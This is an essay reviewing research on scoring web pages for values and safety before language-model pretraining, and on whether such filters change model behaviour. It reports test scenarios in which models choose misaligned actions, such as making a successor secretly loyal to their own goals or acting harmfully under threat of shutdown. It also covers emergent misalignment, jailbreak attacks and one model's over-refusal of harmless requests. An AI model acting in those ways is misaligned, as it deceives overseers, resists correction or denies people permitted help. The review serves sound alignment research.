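| Model's score for the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The safety score was essentially unrelated to reported concern about safety. The rights score correlated with answers to the survey question about explainability almost as closely as with answers to the question about rights.

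The scores and the survey answers were mismatched from the start because the prompt asked whether a text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the participant was. Nearly everyone who mentioned safety also expressed concern about it, so the score could barely distinguish mild worry from alarm. The gaps also differed by type of participant. Business associations expressed far more concern in their public texts than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less.

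The result for the fourth question was more positive. Participants who reported high concern about safety also supported explainability more, regardless of the gap between their text and their survey answers. But both measures come from the survey, so this result doesn't support the model's scores.

The study is less damaging to document scores than it appears from the table. A trade association's submission may stress safety even if the association isn't worried about it, and a model trained on the submission learns from the text. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth either. It would be a mistake, though, to read the text score as a measure of the author's attitude. Readers could not have detected this problem from the figure of 0.99, which would have been just as high if the model had misread every text the same way each time.

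Two earlier studies compared people's writing with their answers to a questionnaire on moral foundations. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021) predicted the moral concerns of 2,691 people from their Facebook posts. The predictions explained 4% of the variation in concern for fairness and 21% for purity. *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (2018) used a simpler score, the number of moral words in people's descriptions of moral situations. This score's correlations with the questionnaire ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. The total word count correlated more strongly, at 0.12 to 0.29. A developer who scored documents by counting moral words would partly be measuring their length.

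### How much can noise explain?

A low correlation doesn't always mean that a score measures the wrong thing. Random error in either measure also lowers, or attenuates, the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose that a kindness score has a reliability of 0.60, that readers' ratings have a reliability of 0.50, and that the correlation without any random error would be 0.80. The developer will observe:

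0.80 × √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.80 × 0.548 ≈ 0.44

The score is a good measure despite its observed correlation of 0.44 with readers' ratings, so a developer would be wrong to reject it for that reason. Making the scorer almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.99, would raise the correlation only to 0.56, because the readers' ratings would still be noisy.

The formula can also rule noise out as an excuse. If the survey answers in the consultation study had a reliability of only 0.50, and the model's scores 0.99, the corrected correlations would be:

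- safety: 0.029 / √(0.99 × 0.50) ≈ 0.04
- rights: 0.176 / √(0.99 × 0.50) ≈ 0.25

So even very unreliable survey answers could not explain the weak results.

The correction depends on using the right reliability estimate. Repeated runs of one prompt capture only one source of error. A distilled classifier gives a document the same score every time, so its reliability appears to be 1, although a slightly different rubric might have produced a different classifier. If the reliability estimate is too high, the corrected correlation will be too low. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If readers and the model make the same mistake, the correlation between their scores goes up, and correcting for noise won't reveal the mistake.

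### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) collects cases in which people and models make the same mistakes. In one study, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's judgments correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but each correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negation words as signs of rejection, but in these conversations negation weakly predicted attraction. Although the raters were predicting an outcome rather than labelling a text, value scores could go wrong in the same way if people and models both mistake politeness for kindness.

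Pita calls this a shortcut, meaning that the scorer relies on a feature that usually accompanies the property. Shortcuts can produce errors that differ between groups. When researchers had models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, the errors correlated with the interviewees' characteristics for 10 of the 19 labels. A classifier trained on the same labels had this problem with only one label, so the task's difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

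The wording of the prompt can also change what a scorer measures. On one set of texts, a model marked the moral foundation of authority 96% more often than people did. With worked examples in the prompt, it marked authority 38% less often than they did. Care, which has a more recognisable vocabulary, was much more stable across the studies that Pita reviews. These models are old, but anyone can repeat the check on a new one by rewording the prompt and seeing whether the errors change direction.

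Pita's remedy, called grain calibration, is to split a property into yes-or-no questions and have the model quote the passage behind each answer. A stated formula then combines the answers. For care, the questions are:

- Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
- Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake, and not just a bad mood?
- Does the writer take a stance towards the suffering?

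The researcher fits the formula's weights to human labels and compares the fitted weights with the theory. If nearly all the weight falls on the first question, the scorer is only detecting words about suffering, even if its scores closely match the human labels.

This makes the scoring easier to inspect, because the formula shows which answers decided the result. It doesn't show how the model arrived at each answer, and the model could use a shortcut there too. Pita describes the method but leaves the demonstration to a later paper. Scoring training data would also require a fourth question, about whether the writer is for or against the behavior described. The guide that recommends withholding supper from an elderly mother could get a "yes" on all three existing questions.

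### What the text leaves out

Sometimes a scorer fails because the answer isn't in the text. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had models read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and predict how each fan rated the experience from 0 to 10. With the best prompt, 69% of predictions were within one point of the fan's rating, compared with 67% for a generic prompt. Switching from GPT 4.1 to the newer GPT 5.2 erased that gain. The type of comment mattered far more. Predictions were within one point for 86% of comments with only positive words and 44% of those with only negative words.

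One fan wrote about an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor, and rated the day an 8. The model predicted a 4. The fan didn't say how much the encounter mattered, so a better prompt could only have helped the model guess. From cases like this, Hong and colleagues conclude that the text puts a limit on accuracy that no engineering can remove.

The argument is sound, but the numbers exaggerate it. Nearly two thirds of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, so a program that answered 9 every time would have been within one point for 65% of them. The model did learn something, since it missed by 1.22 points on average and the constant answer would have missed by 1.96. But the wide gap between positive and negative comments may largely reflect how many happy fans there were. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), concedes that it can't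 fully separate missing information from models' habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. (All three work for Dimension Labs, whose software ran the scoring.)

A value rubric can avoid this ceiling if its questions cover only what a page contains. For example, scorers can check whether a public apology names what the writer did wrong, but they may be unable to tell from its words whether it is sincere.

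### Educational, or just like Wikipedia?

The clearest use of the third test on a pretraining filter comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages as Wikipedia articles. It had to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions:

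| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or less to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and its main text gives 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of its corpus. The average score also rose in each of the 26 subject areas the researchers checked. The score of a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, although the review contained no new information. The score of a classroom activity on binary code, which was already high, hardly changed.

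The FineWeb-Edu rubric covers style, mentioning disorganised writing at the second point and a clear, consistent style at the fourth, so a tidier page should gain something. That can't justify a rise of more than two points for a tea review that is no more use to a teacher after rewriting. A better defence of the classifier is that the rewriting model sometimes broke its instructions. It ended the binary-code page with a new sentence recommending the activity to educators. That page's score did not rise, but similar additions could have raised others.

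Part of the problem comes from the original scorer. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's. The researchers had picked pages on which the two versions' scores differed most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Filters without a written rubric have a similar weakness. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* studied classifiers that learn to recognise a reference collection, and concluded that the "quality" they measure is closely related to similarity to that collection in style or subject.

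### The same test for a value score

To test a value score this way, a researcher would change one thing at a time on a single page. The table uses the care guide again, with a score for how far the author endorses neglect.

| Change | New version | Endorsement score should |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Blunt orders replace "please" and "gently" | Stay the same |
| Genre | The advice becomes a numbered checklist | Stay the same |
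| Length | The page gives the same advice three times | Stay the same |
| Translation | The advice appears in Polish | Stay the same |
| Quotation | A care inspector quotes the guide and condemns it | Fall sharply |
| Substance | The guide recommends a warm supper and a visit at night | Fall sharply |

A Wikipedia-style rewrite would be a poor way to test whether this score is stable. In the rewritten tea review, the customer's praise became a report that "a user" had described the tea that way. The change hardly affects educational value, but it turns endorsement into description, so a stance score should change.

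Which changes to a document shouldn't affect its score depends on what the score measures. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of test answers, treats good writing as relevant to a language exam but not to a measure of collaboration. It also cites an older system whose scores changed by an average of 0.93 points, on a scale from 1 to 6, when an answer repeated its own text.

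The researcher should compare the sizes of the shifts. If blunt wording shifts the care guide's score by 0.8 points and the warm supper shifts it by 1.0, the score is nearly as sensitive to tone as to neglect. The researcher should also score each version several times, count how many pages cross the filter's threshold, and have readers confirm that each edit changed only the intended feature.

### Which value scores have passed?

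There is some evidence that moral-foundation labels still fit a text after translation. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude translate about 50,000 English tweets and Reddit comments into Polish, then trained a classifier for each foundation in each language. He measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random text with the label above a random text without it, where guessing would score 0.5. For care on Reddit, the classifiers scored 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. The gaps between languages were largest for authority, at up to 0.019 across a whole collection.

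The result is encouraging but narrower than the title suggests. Each language had its own classifier, so the study doesn't show that one scorer would give a text and its translation the same score. The Polish texts also kept their English labels, so the study can't show whether Polish readers would see the same values in them. On the tweets from hate speech research, the figures for care were 0.506 and 0.510, which left almost no performance for translation to reduce. The translations also didn't always preserve the tone. In one, a plain English phrase about sleeping with someone became crude.

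Toxicity scorers have failed the quotation test by mislabelling rebuttals of hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues explain that such failures go unnoticed because people use words far more often than they mention them, so a scorer can get most quotations wrong and still have good overall results. A test set for a value score therefore needs a separate group of quotations.

The second test is hard for any score based on Schwartz's values, because neighbouring values overlap. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of people each chose the most prominent of ten values in 1,000 short Russian texts. They agreed 62.4% of the time, so a model can't be expected to separate the values more cleanly than they did.

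A document's value score may also depend on whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's values in 35.9% of story morals written by people, compared with 2.6% of those written by models. With Gemini as the scorer, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Models may put more values into morals, or they may phrase values in ways that other models detect. If phrasing explains the difference, a filter that rewards values would favour machine-written pages. Having a model paraphrase the human morals without changing their content would help distinguish between the two explanations.

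Some of the other scores partly pass the first test. Ratings of how certain a scientific finding sounds agree fairly well with readers' judgements, and so does the pronoun-based score for human-like descriptions of AI. But the pronoun score fails the fourth test, because it is also high for a sentence that denies that language models think. The safety classifier that gave its worst score to chemical safety sheets does poorly on the second test. No one appears to have run all four tests on a value score for whole web pages.

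### Is "good values" one property?

A deeper objection is that no test could validate a score for "good values" because texts don't have such a property. Whether a page is good depends on who reads it and why. A guide to injecting drugs more safely might save an addict's life, but a school would keep it out of its library. A developer training a medical assistant and one training a children's tutor could both read it correctly and give it opposite scores.

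Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty in psychology. Suppose one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on other people, and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Two developers with different ideas of good values would likewise disagree about whether a rubric measures them.

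Disagreement between readers isn't enough to prove the objection. People also disagree about whether a room is hot, even though its temperature can be measured. Cronbach and Meehl point out that early thermometers earned trust partly because they roughly matched people's sense of heat, and later became the better standard because their readings were more consistent and fitted physical laws. A value score could conceivably do the same. But no comparable laws connect compassion in a text with anything else, unless some turn out to connect it with the behaviour of models trained on the text.

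The more practical reply is to measure narrower properties. Both developers can agree that the guide warns about infection, gives usable instructions and doesn't encourage anyone to start taking drugs. They then disagree about how much each property should count for their own purposes.

Even with a narrow definition, models can disagree with experts. Becker and colleagues split moralizing into a moral value, a demand, and an argument linking the two, and prompted models to look for these parts before giving a verdict. The models still found moralizing much more often than the experts did. Pita could answer that the models combined the parts without a fixed formula, and that a formula would show which part they kept getting wrong. That seems right, but the models would still get that part wrong.

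## Do the scores predict how a model trained on the documents behaves?

Removing cruel pages from a corpus may not produce a model that treats people well, even if the scores are accurate. Removing every page that endorses cruelty might change nothing, because the model could pick up the same attitudes elsewhere. It might even make the model worse, if the model no longer recognises cruelty when a user asks for help with it. A crude score might improve a model for reasons its designers never considered. To find out whether a score helps, researchers have to train models on different selections of documents and compare how the models behave.

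### What a fair comparison needs

The models being compared should have the same architecture, amount of training text and final tuning, and differ only in which scored documents they were trained on. Even then, a filter changes several things at once. Suppose a developer removes the 5% of pages that score worst for cruelty and repeats other pages to fill the gap. The new model is trained on less cruelty, but also on less war history and crime reporting, and on some recipes twice. If it behaves better, the developer can't tell which change was responsible.

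It would help to train two more models. The first would be trained without a random 5% of the pages, to show the effect of removing text of any kind. The second would be trained without pages that match the subjects and style of those endorsing cruelty but don't endorse it themselves. The developer would also have to repeat the training from different random starting points, because two runs on the same text don't give identical models.

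Few teams can afford all this. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models takes about 20,000 processor hours and $35,000. They did not repeat their runs from different starting points.

### More or less text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared four main models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text after the blocklist had removed most AI discourse. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

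The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, interviews and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents cover the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and interviews. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect carries over to new scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

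| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after final tuning | Textbook questions, after final tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before the final tuning, filtering lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative portrayals of AI, because the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text about AI. The filtered model may have learned little about how an "AI assistant" behaves. Its answers to a personality test fit this explanation, since they were closer to random guessing and gave it higher scores than the unfiltered model for traits such as psychopathy.

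Part of the gap may also be an artefact. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position, which pulls its rate towards 50% because the team averaged over both answer orders.

The two models with added documents are a better test of portrayal, because their documents share scenarios and genres and differ mainly in what the AI does. Nearly all of the gap between them, 51% against 9%, comes from the good examples. Added misconduct raised the rate by six points on the scenarios it covered and had no effect on the textbook questions. A score that picked out detailed accounts of an AI choosing well would therefore have predicted far more about these models than one that picked out pages about misbehaving AI.

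After the final tuning, however, the model trained on extra text about misconduct did better than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added such text only during midtraining, and about a tenth as much of it, the tuned model's rate was 45%. Documents of the same kind therefore made the final model better or worse depending on when it was trained on them, and a score attached to a document can't capture that difference.

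Filtering also added little when the training data already included the good examples. After final tuning, a model trained with both had a rate of 16% on the article questions, compared with 13% for a model trained with the good examples alone. Models trained on the good examples scored slightly lower on seven general tests, by 2 to 4 points on average.

### What safety scores achieved

Maini and colleagues used their 0-to-5 safety scores to choose and rewrite training text for models with 1.7 billion parameters. After the usual safety tuning, nearly all of the models refused harmful requests. The team therefore fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often they then complied with such requests. Each row from the third onwards adds one more kind of text to the row above.

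| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that score 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus articles with a moral lesson | 20.0% |
| Plus markers in unsafe text | About 8% |

Using the score to keep only the safest pages made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possible explanation is that the model learned less about the world in general, because it was trained only on pages that scored 0, and the rubric gives at least a 2 to pages that touch on politics, religion or medicine.

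The lower rows don't test whether the same score chose the right pages, though they look like a success for it. Each step up to the moral lessons added text that a model had written to show careful explanation, refusal or moral reasoning. Refusals and moral lessons generated from randomly chosen pages might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

Minder and colleagues come closer to a clean test of filtering. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and gave the filtered model the same text as the baseline, in the same order. The only difference was that the filtered model was not trained to predict the pages that scored 3 or more, which contained 5.5% of the tokens. No other text had to replace those pages, so this mostly avoids the usual side effects of removing them.

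This filter did not change which values the model favored. In dilemmas that set 16 values against each other, the filtered model and the baseline both ranked learning and creativity highest. Models trained on first-person value reflections from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest. A model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining but not afterward also chose risky actions, such as deception, about 18 percentage points less often than the baseline.

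The result is evidence against filtering with this particular classifier. It is weaker evidence about the effect of removing harmful text such as cruelty, because the filter mostly removed spam and source code, and a stronger model judged most of the flagged pages to be harmless.

The score may not have mattered much to how well the reflections worked either. In smaller models, reflections on flagged pages and random harmless pages together worked better than reflections on either kind alone. If the benefit came from commenting on dangerous material, reflections on flagged pages should have been enough, unless those runs had too few reflections.

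Predictions also depend on which behaviour the developer cares about. Reflections added only at the end of pretraining barely changed a model's value priorities, but they protected it against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) at least as well as early ones did. A model may also comply with few harmful requests partly because it refuses too much in general. When Minder and colleagues tested the model that Maini and colleagues had released, it refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14 to 17% for their own small models. Maini's team had found no excess refusals on a different test.

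### Tracing influence through the model

Reddy and colleagues propose using gradients instead of a rubric. A gradient is the set of small changes to a model's parameters that would make it better at predicting a given text. If similar changes would make the model better at predicting both a training example and an unsafe answer, training on the example should make the model more likely to give that kind of answer. They compress each gradient into a short list of numbers so that they can compare examples with less computation.

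They applied the method to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of a large set of unsafe answers. For comparison, they had a language model score the same collection with the rubric by Maini and colleagues and removed the worst-scoring 20%. They fine-tuned three small models on each version, then attacked them by adding strings of characters optimised to break their refusals. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

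| Model | Full collection | Filtered by rubric | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by rubric achieved almost nothing, but the comparison put the rubric at a disadvantage because Tulu 3 is already fairly clean. The judge must have removed many harmless examples to fill its quota of 20%. It removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three sets of mathematics problems, which suggests that it chose more or less at random among examples with the same score. The rubric might do better on raw web pages, which contain more unsafe text.

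Still, the gradient method found a pattern in the same collection that the rubric missed. Besides failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, it tended to remove plain requests for a short program. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct examples may reinforce a habit of complying immediately. They call these patterns suggestive because they haven't tested the effect of removing only those examples.

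They also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For instance, training on insecure code can lead a model to give malicious advice. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones with the gradients of harmful answers from the affected models. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure program, the insecure one was the closer match 87% of the time for a Mistral model and 60% for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. Scoring for moral content would give no reason to flag either program, although a security review would flag the insecure one.

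Tracing influence still requires value judgements, because somebody has to choose the unsafe answers that serve as the target. The computation needed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Processing Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 processors. If web pages were about as long as Tulu 3's examples, 500 million of them would take roughly 4,300 processor hours, less than the FineWeb team used to score its corpus for educational value.

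*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in web text. The team used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which match recognisable ideas. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and "uncensored" chatbot personas. Some of these features can cause misalignment by themselves. When the team strengthened one of them in a Gemma 3 model that had learned only good advice, 62% of the model's answers became misaligned.

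The team then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated such features. Near the top were fan pages about villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. A safety rubric would probably flag some of these for violence or insults but miss much of the sarcasm. And a developer should want to keep the first-person accounts of abuse.

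It is also unclear whether the pages do any harm. Vetter and colleagues paired the text of the top pages with suitable questions and fine-tuned three models on the pairs. Misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and many answers became incoherent. But training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote with the same pages as inspiration produced misaligned answers up to 11% of the time. The pages' content made some difference, since synthetic pairs based on random pages had a weaker effect. For Gemma 3 at the same training settings, the rates were 4% for random pages and 10% for the selected ones.

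A rubric would often miss the documents that do harm. Failed tool calls and short coding tasks look innocent, while villain stories look bad but had little effect in their original wording. However, Vetter's team fine-tuned finished chatbots, which only roughly approximates pretraining. The stories may have helped create the harmful features during pretraining, and only a pretraining experiment could show that.

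### Tone, assertion and fact

A score is more likely to predict behaviour if it measures the feature of a text that a model learns from. Emotional tone would be a convenient feature because software can measure it easily. If gloomy text alone made models hostile, developers could score tone and would have little need for a value rubric.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested this with four collections of synthetic news articles, research papers and policy briefs about how people use AI. The collections cover the same tasks and settings but differ in the main motive they attribute to users. In one version of a policy brief, researchers use AI to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners, for the public's benefit. In another, they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. After fine-tuning on the collection about exploitative users, a 32-billion-parameter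 Qwen model saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests. Models trained on the other three collections did so for at most 2%.

The exploitative collection is also gloomier than the others, so the researchers trained two more models on emotional accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. These models described a user as manipulative in about 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the model that had read about exploitative users, so negative tone alone doesn't explain the effect. Bad examples of AI conduct don't explain it either. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained on the misalignment documents from Tice and colleagues agreed with claims that users are exploitative only 8% of the time.

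The effect on the model seems to come from general claims about what people are like. Existing value rubrics could easily miss these claims, because a sober report can say that most users cheat without endorsing cheating, and may depict the AI only as a tool. Even when such documents made up only 1% of the fine-tuning tokens, the model's agreement with their claims was 64%, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

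Another possible feature is whether a text states its values outright or leaves readers to infer them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that present animal welfare as something competent institutions routinely consider, without ever saying that people should care about animals. On a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate answers to users' questions.

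This doesn't show that implying a value works better than asserting it. The model trained on documents had about 27 times as many relevant training tokens, and the researchers did not compare the documents with an openly moralising version. Besides implying the value, the documents assert that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy, which makes them favourable AI discourse. The document-trained model's advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

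Minder and colleagues have some evidence that the voice in which a text states its values affects how a model behaves. In their smaller models, first-person reflections made a model follow the team's written values more closely, while third-person versions and neutral summaries left it close to the baseline on that test. A rubric that scores only the content of a moral comment would treat the first-person and third-person versions alike.

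Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, tried to leave values out of the training documents altogether. The documents retell real scientific papers about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another, and about losses that can't be undone. In the test, a model divides a quota between a harmful and a harmless source, under pressure that rises from a neutral request to a threat of shutdown. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters made 70 harmful decisions out of 300 before the extra training and none afterwards.

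To check that careful prose wasn't responsible for the improvement, the researchers wrote a control collection with the same length, style and pattern of reasoning but no ecology. It brought no improvement on a smaller model. The subject matter therefore seems to matter, but the control can't show that facts work better than ethics, since the researchers didn't test an ethical version of the same cases. The selection of facts wasn't neutral either, because Northen and Wang chose cases that support preserving living systems and excluded any document that presents human deprivation as a good outcome. Still, a rubric that counts moral language would score the ecology documents low, although they changed the model's decisions a great deal.

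### Small models, simple tests and synthetic text

The pretraining experiments all used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and results can change with scale. When Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, early reflections reduced risky choices by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 18 for the larger model and corpus. Whether the effect keeps growing with scale is unknown. The studies by Kumar's team and by Northen and Wang used larger models, but they gave finished models extra training instead of training new ones from scratch.

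Most of the tests are also very simple. Choosing between two described actions is very different from working for hours with real tools, which the models of Tice and colleagues can't do. Even two simple tests can give conflicting results. The Llama model that made no harmful decisions when dividing a quota had to pick from a fixed list in another test, and there it chose badly in 64% of scenarios at the two highest levels of pressure. A Qwen model almost stopped making harmful choices from the list, but its harmful decisions about quotas fell only from 109 to 85.

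The strongest effects also come from synthetic documents, which are much more concentrated than anything on the web. For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the right choice. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, had far weaker effects. They suggest that too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply lessons from everyday settings to high-stakes ones. An ordinary web page that mentions a trustworthy AI in passing is probably closer to the fiction than to the synthetic documents, so ranking real pages by how well their AI behaves may have a much smaller effect than the fall from 45% to 9%.

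None of these teams trained models on web pages from several levels of a value score. They removed or kept whole groups of pages, or added their own text, so their results can't show whether a page that scores 4 improves a model's behavior more than a page that scores 3.
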